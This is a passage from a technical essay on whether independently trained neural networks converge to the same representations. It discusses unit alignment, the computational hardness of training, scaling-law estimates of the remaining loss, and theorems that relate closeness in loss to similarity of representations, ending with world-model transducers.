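According to *Contravariance Theory*, the kink argument applies to the hidden units of the MLP, which have their own nonlinearities. A version of it applies to attention heads. Whole heads can be matched between networks, but the coordinates inside a head can change in ways that cancel out. The residual stream has no privileged axes, because the parts that read from it and write to it can compensate for a change of coordinates. The residual streams of two transformers can therefore agree up to an affine map at every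 depth without sharing any individual units.

This may explain why Kapoor and colleagues found weak evidence of privileged axes in vision transformers. A test that matches single units in the residual stream would miss such axes even if the MLP units matched well.

### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi argue that minimality should be judged by comparing the number of units a task requires in a layer with the width of that layer, not by the total number of weights. Counting weights makes minimality look implausible because large networks have far more than they seem to need. One common size of vision transformer has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP, which may not be many for recognising the variety of things in natural images. Yamins and Nayebi also point out that language models' loss on new text keeps falling as model size, data and computing power increase together,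 which suggests that the added capacity is useful.

But this shows only that some of the added units are useful. Yamins and Nayebi treat the required fraction as an open empirical question and suggest estimating it by removing units, narrowing single layers or retraining networks with restricted widths.

The theory is compatible with the capacity hypothesis, which predicts that larger models are more alike, if a harder task or a stricter loss target makes use of the larger models' extra units. The two might seem to conflict because spare units make minimality less likely.

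It's also unclear whether training avoids the exceptional weights. They have probability zero when weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, but training doesn't choose weights this way. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for training to favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open. Training does sometimes move weights towards a set of measure zero. In the residual networks that Arditi and colleagues studied, for example, SGD drove products of weights to zero. Weights that are only near an exception can also be a problem, because the factors in L can become very large there.

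### Alignment before and after each nonlinearity

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of AlexNet, a convolutional image network, that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They used contrastive learning, and softplus units with added noise to imitate neurons. To measure alignment at each layer, they used responses to 10,000 images to predict each unit in one copy from the units in the same layer of another.

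Linear regression predicted the units well before each nonlinearity. In the middle layers, its predictions were only moderately accurate after the nonlinearity but improved again before the next one. Zippering is named for this repeated separating and rejoining.

Undoing the softplus, applying a linear map and reapplying the softplus predicted the later responses much better. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did not do substantially better than this. So most of what the networks shared after the nonlinearity came from a linear relationship before it.

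This is good evidence for weak alignment, but it counts against complete strong alignment. If B's preactivations were the same as A's in a different order, applying softplus to both would preserve that relationship, and linear regression would work equally well before and after. The drop means that many units don't have exact partners. Unit matching, which should have done well under strong alignment, gave the worst predictions of all the methods.

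Yamins and Nayebi suggest that each network also carries task-irrelevant information specific to its random initialization, and that the next layer discards most of it. That would explain why the networks become similar again. Their suggestion is compatible with the approximate theorem, which allows mismatches among units that the task doesn't require. But without values for m(ε) and κ, we can't tell from the measurements how many units should have matched.

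Thobani and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods in recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice. Unit matching predicted one animal's neurons from the others' least well, linear regression did better, and correcting for the nonlinearity improved the predictions further. The recordings covered only a small sample of neurons and probably missed many of those neurons' closest partners. In human brain scans, the correction made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the scans average over too many neurons.

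### Varying the difficulty in recurrent networks

A more direct test is to vary the difficulty of the task. *Contravariance Theory* reports that Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this with recurrent networks trained from different random starts. On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics (how their activity changes over time) were more alike, but their weights were less alike.

The contravariance principle predicts the result for dynamics. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the differences in weights to reordered, rescaled and redundant units, which allow many sets of weights to produce the same computation. But this also happens on easy tasks, so it doesn't explain why the differences grow with difficulty.

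Other experiments show that simple tasks can allow several different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks with identical settings on the same tasks and found a handful of qualitatively different types of solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, although one group of units remained relatively independent in most training runs.

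Networks can also look alike because of how we train them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises a network if linear regression can predict its activity from that of networks trained earlier. On tasks commonly used in neuroscience, this produced solutions that ordinary training had not produced. The usual solutions store information in stable or slowly changing patterns of activity, whereas the new ones store it in patterns that keep changing. Some of the new solutions also performed better than the usual ones under difficult conditions outside the training data.

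Ordinarily trained networks therefore resemble each other on these tasks because of the bias of training as well as the demands of the task. The contravariance principle predicts that the alternatives become rarer as tasks get harder, and running the same search on a series of increasingly hard tasks would be a good test of this.

### Agents that remember only what they need

All the theorems about units rely on particular nonlinear functions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a weaker kind of convergence that doesn't depend on a network's architecture. The result concerns an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and must rely on its memory of what it has seen and done. For instance, a robot at a junction may need to remember a sign it passed earlier.

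Nayebi turns prediction into a series of bets. In each bet, the agent says whether a certain event will happen if it takes a given sequence of actions. Its regret is

1 − (its chance of winning) / (the best possible chance of winning).

If the event has a probability of 80%, an agent that always bets on it has no regret, and one that always bets against it has a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Suppose the robot could have seen either of two signs. The event has a probability of 80% after the first sign and 20% after the second, but the junction looks the same either way. If the robot's memory is also the same, it must bet on the event with the same probability q after both signs. Its regret is then 0.75(1 − q) after the first sign and 0.75q after the second, which averages 0.375 for any q. If 10% of the evaluation consists of such cases, the average regret is at least 0.0375. An agent with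 lower regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two signs in at least some of these cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that have to work in several environments without being told which one they are in.

Two agents could both remember the sign and still have different memories, since one might also store the sign's colour. Nayebi rules this out by assuming that each agent's memory is minimal, meaning that it distinguishes two histories only if they require different bets, ignoring bets that are close to even. If two such agents have regret that approaches zero on the same tests, and the tests cover every difference that matters, their memories must divide the histories into the same groups and can differ only in how those groups are labelled.

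Adding a test can split a group of histories in two, so a more demanding set of tests determines more of the memory's content. But any invertible function can relabel the memory, and it need not preserve distances or even nearest neighbours. The result also covers only the histories in the evaluation, and an agent doesn't have to represent differences that its tasks don't test.

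## Why is the global optimum out of reach?

The uniqueness theorems describe networks that have reached an optimum. Whether a real network can reach one depends on what it is optimising, because "optimum" can mean at least four things:

- the lowest training loss, which the network reaches by fitting its examples as well as its architecture allows
- the lowest loss on the true distribution, meaning all the data that the same source could produce
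- the smallest network that fits the data
- the simplest explanation of the data, meaning the shortest program that reproduces them.

Minimizing the training loss can conflict with minimizing the loss on the true distribution. Suppose 70% of people would call an ambiguous photograph a wolf and 30% a husky, and the training set contains the photograph once, with the label "husky". The training loss is lowest if the network gives "husky" a probability of 1, but the loss on the true distribution is lowest at 0.3.

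### Exact training is hard in the worst case

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit is on if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and off otherwise. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly.

Their proof is a reduction, which quickly turns any instance of a known hard problem into a training set. The hard problem is set splitting, which asks whether we can divide some items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. With three items and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, for example, the network gets three inputs, one per item. The negative examples are the single items (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The positive examples are (0, 0, 0) and the two subsets, (1, 1, 0) and (0,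 1, 1).

The groups {1, 3} and {2} solve the splitting problem and also give the network's weights. One hidden unit is on when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½, and the other is on when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½. The output is positive when both are on. This network classifies all six examples correctly.

Weights that fit the examples also give a valid grouping, in which items belong together if their negative examples turn off the same hidden unit. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both turn a unit off but (0, 0, 0) doesn't, then (1, 1, 0) must turn it off too, because its weighted sum is even lower. That would misclassify a positive example, so items 1 and 2 can't share a group. Six extra examples rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the hidden units.

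A fast training algorithm would therefore solve set splitting quickly, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. But the difficulty depends on the network as well as the data. Blum and Rivest found a variant of their network that is just as hard to train, yet a single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify the same data. Linear programming can train that unit quickly.

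Similar results hold for ReLU networks. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising the squared error of even one ReLU is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If a perfect fit exists, linear programming can find it for one ReLU, but the problem is NP-hard for two or more. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard to train even with only two inputs. Accepting an error within a fixed factor of the lowest doesn't remove the difficulty, because training can be hard even when the lowest error is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero.

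NP-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if NP differs from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. According to Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026), most researchers believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, November 28, 2026) still described the question as unsolved.

### Optimal weights can be irrational

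Some training problems may be even harder than those in NP. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) shows that training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are complete for a class called the existential theory of the reals, or ∃ℝ. This class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, so these problems might remain hard even if P equalled NP.

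Their proof uses specially designed architectures that would be easy to train if every unit in one layer were connected to every unit in the next. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

Data points can be placed so that any network that fits them must contain certain sloping sections, whose slopes stand for unknown numbers. Further data points force these numbers to satisfy equations of the form X + Y = Z or XY = 1. For example, Y + Y = X and XY = 1 give X² = 2, so X must be √2 or −√2. Some training sets made of whole numbers therefore have no exact solution with rational weights. A computer that stores each weight to a fixed number of digits can only approximate the optimum in these cases.

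For activation functions such as the sigmoid, we don't know whether any algorithm can always decide if a given error is attainable, as *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes.

All these results concern the worst case, and most concern exact optima. Abrahamsen and colleagues leave open whether getting within ε of the lowest error is equally hard. For a single ReLU with bounded weights and labels, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within ε, and its running time grows polynomially with the amount of data but exponentially with 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the exponent by 100. They also show that, under a plausible but unproven assumption, no algorithm that works for every ε can be fundamentally faster.

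Some networks are easy to train exactly. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) note in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* that a standard form of regression finds the optimum of fully connected linear networks. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks of fixed size in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit.

### Large networks can fit their training data

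The hardness proofs for ReLU networks need more data points than hidden units. With at least one hidden unit per example, fitting the data exactly becomes easy. Suppose a network has to map the inputs 1, 2 and 3 to 5, 1 and 4. Use three ReLUs that switch on at 0, 1 and 2:

f(x) = 5 ReLU(x) − 9 ReLU(x − 1) + 7 ReLU(x − 2).

Only the first ReLU is on at x = 1, so its weight must be 5. At x = 2, that ReLU contributes 10, so the next weight must be −9. We find the last weight the same way. If each input is a vector, we can project the inputs onto a random line and fit them in order along it. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) also constructs zero-loss solutions without gradient descent, including for deep networks.

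This construction reaches the lowest possible training loss, but its hidden layer encodes only where each input falls on the chosen line and doesn't depend on the targets. Two networks that use different lines can both fit the data perfectly and have very different representations.

Gradient descent can also find perfect fits. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that it does so for sufficiently wide networks with smooth activation functions, squared error, random starting weights and a small enough step size. Let y be the vector of targets and u(k) the network's predictions after k steps. The errors then approximately follow

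y − u(k + 1) = (I − ηG)(y − u(k)),

where η is the step size and G is the table of inner products between the gradients of the predictions. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to change the output, so G stays almost constant. If its smallest eigenvalue is λ, every component of the error shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ per step. With ηλ = 0.01, less than 0.005% of the error remains after 1,000 steps.

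The required widths are impractically large. For residual networks, the bound grows as the fourth power of the number of training examples, so a million images would need on the order of 10²⁴ units per layer. Some earlier bounds grew as the 24th power, according to *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019). *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reduces the requirement to a number of weights proportional to the number of examples, which is much closer to practice.

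The proof by Du and colleagues relies on the weights staying near their random starting values. Wang (2026) points out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* that networks in this regime behave essentially like linear models and don't learn meaningful features. Such a theorem explains how training can reach zero loss, but not why the resulting representations should reflect the world.

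Wang's own theorem allows the weights to move further and covers many architectures, including transformers. From almost every starting point, gradient descent gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, and every such point outside a measure-zero set of weights is a global minimum. But a small gradient doesn't by itself guarantee a small excess loss, since the loss surface can be nearly flat well above its minimum.

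Large language models may also have too few parameters (trainable numbers) to memorise their data. DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

### When the minimum is at infinity

Classifiers trained with cross-entropy face a different obstacle. If the network can classify every training example correctly, then without a penalty on the weights no finite weights minimise the loss. Take a classifier with one weight w, and two examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The average loss is

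log(1 + e^(−w)).

The loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. It approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. The same happens with more inputs if the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives the general argument that once a set of weights separates the classes, multiplying all those weights by a larger number always brings the loss closer to zero.

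The weights can therefore converge only in direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that for linear classifiers this direction gives the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, while the error in the direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about 1,000 but only halves the error in the direction. A classifier can thus have almost no excess loss while its weights still point noticeably away from the limiting direction.

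Language models face a similar problem because most tokens never follow a given context in the training data. Suppose "doctor" follows a certain context 60% of the time, "lawyer" 40%, and "run" never. To match these frequencies, the logit of "doctor" must exceed that of "lawyer" by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which finite weights can achieve. But the logit of "run" would have to be infinitely lower than both, because a softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly zero.

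*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses this case with fixed embeddings and trainable readout weights. If the data allow the loss to approach its lower bound, one part of the weights converges to finite values that give the right odds between tokens that occur. The other part grows without limit in a direction that separates these tokens from the rest. Weight decay would keep the optimum finite but make it depend on the strength of the penalty.

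### How far are language models from the true distribution?

A low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on the true distribution. Most long passages occur only once in a training set, so we see one continuation but not how likely the alternatives were. We can't measure the lowest possible loss directly because we don't know the true probabilities, so researchers estimate it by training models of many sizes and extrapolating.

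The Chinchilla researchers fitted the law

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes E as the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms measure the cost of having too few parameters and too little data. Together they estimate the ε of a given model.

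The 2022 fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the law to data from the original study and found significantly different values for E and β. The refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two fits give the following losses in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms.

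| Fit | E | Cost of limited parameters | Cost of limited data | Gap above E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The estimated gap falls by more than a third, although the predicted total loss changes by only about 2%. Most of the difference comes from E, which nobody can observe. Rounding also affects the estimate. With the original exponents to four decimal places, the 2022 gap is 0.23 instead of 0.25.

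If E is the true entropy of the text, the gap is the average KL divergence per token between the model and the true distribution. With a gap of about 0.16 nats per token, the log-probability that the model assigns to a 1,000-token passage is on average about 157 nats too low. Under the corrected fit, no finite model would close the gap completely, and halving it would take about 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as much data, or roughly 49 times the computation.

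Later work shows that these estimates depend on the fitting method. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which searches for the five constants from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that fitting the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself changes the constants. The method of counting parameters matters less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tries three and finds no meaningful change.

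The formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different law that usually predicts losses more accurately than the Chinchilla formula. An error in the formula could affect E even more than the predicted losses, because E describes models far larger than any in the data. E also applies to one family of models and training methods, so it could be higher than the true entropy if these share a limitation. The figure of 0.16 nats is best read as a rough estimate for one model from 2022.

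### The smallest network and the shortest program

Finding the smallest network is hard even if we already know the function it should compute. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) shows that, even for functions of a single input, it is NP-hard to compute the exact minimum number of hidden units a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given function to within a set tolerance. For one input, the proof turns a logical formula into a function that needs no hidden units if the formula can't be satisfied and at least three if it can. An algorithm that finds the smallest network would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

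This suggests that m(ε), the measure of difficulty in *Contravariance Theory*, may be hard to compute, since it is also a minimum number of units. But the theorems about unit matching don't require the smallest possible network, since a network can have no redundant units even if a completely different design would need fewer units.

The simplest explanation is out of reach in a stronger sense. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, and no algorithm can compute it for all data. To see why, suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. We could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order and outputs the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can produce, which is a contradiction.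 We can sometimes find a shorter program, but we have no general way to prove it is the shortest, because some shorter candidates may still be running and we can't always tell whether they will stop.

The simplicity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues requires only a shared preference that training can compute, such as a penalty on large weights, rather than the shortest program. However, when an argument does rely on the shortest program, we can't assume that any training method finds it, or that two methods that miss it do so in the same way.

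### Which obstacle matters for representations?

The third claim in the argument from optimality is only that training gets within a small ε of the lowest loss, so irrational weights and weights that grow forever are not serious objections. The worst-case results are more relevant because they show that a general guarantee of success is unlikely. But they rely on specially constructed data, and large networks often fit real training data almost perfectly.

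Perfect training performance, however, is too weak a condition to support the argument, because the network that sorts its inputs along a random line reaches zero training loss without learning anything about the world. A network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and which one it reaches depends on the implicit bias of its training.

The most important obstacle is therefore the remaining loss on the true distribution. Only the lowest loss on this distribution, rather than on a particular training set, could give networks trained on different samples a common target. More parameters and data bring a model closer to this target, but the scaling laws predict that some gap will always remain. The argument thus depends on its fourth claim, that models with nearly the lowest loss also have nearly the same representation.

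## Do two nearly optimal models have nearly the same representation?

The fourth claim in the argument from optimality, that closeness in loss means closeness in representation, is true in one simple situation. Let θ stand for the numbers that describe a solution. Suppose the loss L has a single minimum at θ\* and rises at least as steeply as a parabola around it:

L(θ) ≥ L(θ\*) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖².

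The constant μ measures how strongly the loss curves upward in its flattest direction. If the loss at θ is within ε of the minimum, then (μ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖² is at most ε, so

‖θ − θ\*‖ ≤ √(2ε/μ).

With ε = 0.01 and μ = 2, every near-optimal solution lies within 0.1 of the optimum, and any two of them lie within 0.2 of each other. With μ = 0.0002, the same ε allows a distance of up to 10 from the optimum. The distance bound scales with the square root of the excess loss, so halving the bound requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter of its value.

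If the loss is completely flat in some direction, μ is zero and there is no bound. Parameter symmetries, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit, create many flat directions in weight space. These don't necessarily matter, because θ can describe the representation up to the permitted transformations instead of the weights. But for the bound to hold, the loss must then rise whenever the representation changes by anything other than a permitted transformation.

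The planes example shows that two nearly optimal models can have different representations. Suppose the two-unit network has to report all three inputs, with variances of 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.99 for x₃. The best network keeps x₁ and x₂ and has a loss of 0.99. A network that keeps x₁ and x₃ has a loss of 1, which is within 0.01 of the optimum, but it represents x₃ instead of x₂. If x₃ had a variance of 0.5, a network that keeps x₁ could tilt its plane by only about 8 degrees and stay within 0.01 of the optimum.

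### Nearly equal outputs from different representations

For softmax models, the loss is almost flat in the logits of unlikely answers. Suppose one language model gives the token "run" a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a hundred million, and the other tokens keep their relative odds. The logit of "run" relative to the others differs by log 100, or about 4.6, but the KL divergence from the first model to the second is about 0.0000036 nats. The gap of 0.16 nats per token estimated for Chinchilla is about 44,000 times larger.

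The proof of linear identifiability recovers a model's final representation from its logits, and it gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones. A difference in the logits of unlikely answers can therefore change the representation a lot while barely affecting the loss.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two softmax models can be arbitrarily small even when their representations are far from linearly related.

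We can illustrate their construction with four labels and a two-unit final layer. In the first model, the unembeddings of "cat", "dog", "truck" and "ship" all have length ρ and point east, north, west and south, respectively. Each image's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's unembedding. The second model swaps the directions for "dog" and "truck", so the unembedding and image embeddings for "dog" point west, and those for "truck" point north.

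In both models, an image has a logit of ρ for its own label, 0 for the two neighbouring labels and −ρ for the opposite one. The correct label therefore has the same probability in both, 1/(1 + e^(−ρ))². The models disagree only about which wrong label is least likely, and the KL divergence between them is

ρ(e^(−ρ) − e^(−2ρ)) / (1 + e^(−ρ))².

This is 0.13 at ρ = 3 and 0.0005 at ρ = 10. The embeddings do not change as ρ grows, and no linear map turns one set into the other. Cats and trucks are at opposite points in the first model, so a linear map would have to keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles.

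The two canonical correlations in this example are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Other rearrangements make both correlations 0, such as doubling the angle of each of five labels evenly spaced around a circle. Nielsen and colleagues built a pair of two-unit models by permuting labels in this way and measured the effect of longer unembeddings.

| Length of unembeddings, ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
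|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The theorem requires more labels than units. One corollary directly contradicts the fourth claim. If every input in a dataset has only one correct label, the lowest possible loss is zero, and both models' losses approach zero as ρ grows. So two models can come arbitrarily close to the optimum without their representations becoming any more alike.

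An image near the border between two clusters has two plausible labels, and its second most plausible label may change when the clusters move. If images filled the space right up to the borders, the KL divergence between the two models could level off above zero. Each model's own loss would still approach zero, which is all the fourth claim assumes.

The construction depends on probabilities that approach zero. Suppose instead that there are finitely many inputs, that the true distribution gives every answer a probability of at least δ, and that some model with the given width matches this distribution exactly. As a model's excess loss shrinks to zero, its probabilities must approach the true probabilities, and its logits must approach the true logits. If the diversity condition holds, its final representation becomes unique up to a linear map.

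The fourth claim is therefore correct in this case, but it applies only when the excess loss is well below δ. In the "run" example, changing the probability by a factor of 100 raised the loss by only 3.6 times the probability itself. Language models have tens of thousands of tokens, and as Nielsen and colleagues note, often only a few are plausible in a given context.

### Ten classes around a circle

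To see whether training produces such pairs, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Each network's final representation had two units, which made it easy to plot. Images of the same class formed clusters, but the order of the clusters varied between networks.

In all ten networks, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. Aeroplanes were next to birds in only five. Frogs came between them in four others, and the tenth network's order differed even more. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating very similar classes would harm performance, but that other classes have several equally good positions.

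Two of these networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network's representation, and between automobiles and horses in the other's. The mean canonical correlation between the two representations was 0.55.

This pair shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but it doesn't test the theorem's main case. The networks' predictions were far from identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. They also weren't close to a perfect loss on new images. A loss of 1.18 corresponds to a geometric mean probability, across images, of about 31% for the correct class.

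The two-unit layer is an even greater limitation. Around a circle, each class can have only two immediate neighbours, so ten classes cannot all be next to each other. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 512 units in its final layer, and with nine or more units, all ten class means can be equally far apart, as in neural collapse. Swapping two of them is then a reflection, and CCA is invariant to reflections, so this kind of permutation would no longer make the representations different.

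Language models can't avoid the problem in the same way, because they have far more tokens than units and can't place all the tokens equally far apart. But they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions in which to place related tokens near one another, so we can't infer from a two-dimensional experiment how often training would arrange those tokens differently.

### A stricter distance between models

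Nielsen and colleagues define another measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. Unlike KL divergence, it gives unlikely answers the same weight as likely ones.

To calculate the distance, we choose a reference label y₀. For each other label y, we find the standard deviation over inputs of the log-odds, log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), and divide the log-probabilities of y and y₀ by it. We do the same for the second model, then take the standard deviation over inputs of the difference between the two models' scaled log-probabilities. The distance is essentially the largest result for any label or, if greater, the largest result of a similar calculation with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged.

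Scaling the log-odds keeps the distance between two models from shrinking just because their unembeddings are long. Multiplying every logit by the same factor multiplies the log-odds and their standard deviation by that factor, so the scaled log-odds don't change. For the pairs in the table above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell by a factor of almost 10,000.

Under this distance, closeness does imply similarity. If two models with M units are within ε of each other and satisfy a slightly stronger diversity condition, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most

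2Mε.

The dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1. It compares the two models' log-odds, which are linear functions of the embeddings, and is unaffected by rotations or by rescaling individual log-odds. The bound has a factor of 2 because each log-odds value combines two log-probabilities, and a factor of M because it adds up the errors in M log-odds. The same bound applies to the unembeddings.

The bound is useful only when 2Mε is below 1. With two units, the distance must be less than 0.25. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which gives a bound of 6.2 on a quantity that can't exceed 1. With 1,000 units, the distance would have to be below 0.0005. For two quantities scaled to variance 1, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − correlation), so corresponding log-odds in the two models would need a correlation of at least 0.9999995.

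Representations seem to stay more similar than the bound guarantees. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to one model's embeddings until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, although the bound allowed values up to 1. They suggest that a tighter bound may exist.

They also tested whether wider networks are closer under this distance. The inputs were points in a plane, and each point's label depended on its direction from the origin, with opposite slices of the circle sharing a label. They trained 20 networks for each combination of width (16 to 256) and number of labels (4 to 18). As width increased, the average distance between the networks' representations fell, and so did the spread of those distances.

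This result agrees with the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, but it comes from an artificial task with two-unit representations. The comparison included only networks with more than 90% accuracy, which excluded many of the narrow ones when there were many labels. The comparison doesn't show whether width helped directly or by making the networks more accurate. The theorem doesn't explain why wider networks would have more similar representations. Cross-entropy training only weakly constrains the probabilities of unlikely answers, so any agreement about them must come largely from the implicit bias of training.

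### Hidden states that produce the same world

Softmax models turn a representation into a single prediction. A model of an environment also needs a hidden state that carries information from one step to the next. We can ask whether two such models with nearly the same behaviour must have nearly the same states.

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models to build efficient simulations for testing AI agents. An agent encounters the world only through its actions and their outcomes, so if two simulations give the same outcome probabilities for every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart. The paper calls this collection of probabilities an interface. It corresponds to the function a network computes.

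A transducer is a machine that produces an interface. At each step it receives an action, emits an output and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the current state. One transducer reduces to another if merging some of its states gives exactly the other's states and probabilities. For example, a machine that cycles through four states to print 010101… reduces to a machine with two states.

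Rosas and colleagues show that for two restricted types of transducer, called linear and predictive, all those for the same interface reduce to the same smallest one, so they share a common structure. They also show that transducers in general don't always reduce this way.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a simple example of the failure. The interface begins with a start symbol, followed by either endless zeros or endless ones, each with probability 50%. The two possible actions, A and B, don't affect these probabilities.

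One machine tosses a coin as it prints the start symbol and enters either a "zeros" state or a "ones" state. Another tosses two coins and stores both results. If the next action is A, it prints the first result forever, and if the action is B, it prints the second forever. An observer can't tell the machines apart. But if the first coin lands on 0 and the second on 1, the second machine is in a state that the first machine doesn't have, which leads to 0 after A and 1 after B.

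Allowing small errors doesn't solve the problem. Cifuentes defines an approximate reduction as one that can misstate the probability of any event involving the next output and new state by up to δ. No transducer can be an approximate reduction of both machines with δ below 1/2. The two machines already have identical interfaces, so making their behaviour more accurate can't help.

The second machine isn't a predictive transducer, because a predictive transducer's hidden state can't contain any information about the future that past actions and outputs don't reveal. The first machine isn't predictive either, because it tosses the coin before it prints the result. Each interface has a unique smallest predictive transducer, and every other predictive transducer for that interface reduces to it. Its states are groups of histories that give the same predictions, much like the minimal memories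 in Nayebi's theorem about agents. In the coin example it has four states: before the start symbol, just after it, zeros, and ones.

In a linear transducer, the hidden state is a vector. Each action-output pair has its own matrix, which multiplies the vector, and a weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the probability of the whole sequence so far. The entries can be negative, so we can't always interpret them as probabilities of being in particular states. Rosas and colleagues describe a trade-off in which allowing negative values makes a world model more compact but harder to interpret.

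The smallest linear transducer is unique up to an invertible linear map. Both coin machines reduce to the same three-dimensional transducer, because a linear transducer only has to track the mixture of states that the history allows. After the start symbol, the second machine's mixture contains all four combinations of coin results in equal parts, which gives the same predictions as an equal mixture of "zeros" and "ones".

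### Do small changes in behaviour stay small?

If one transducer approximately reduces to another with error δ, their output probabilities after n steps differ by at most (n + 1)δ. Similar structure therefore produces similar behaviour, at least in the short run. Cifuentes also proves results in the opposite direction, from similar behaviour to similar structure, and the fourth claim depends on these.

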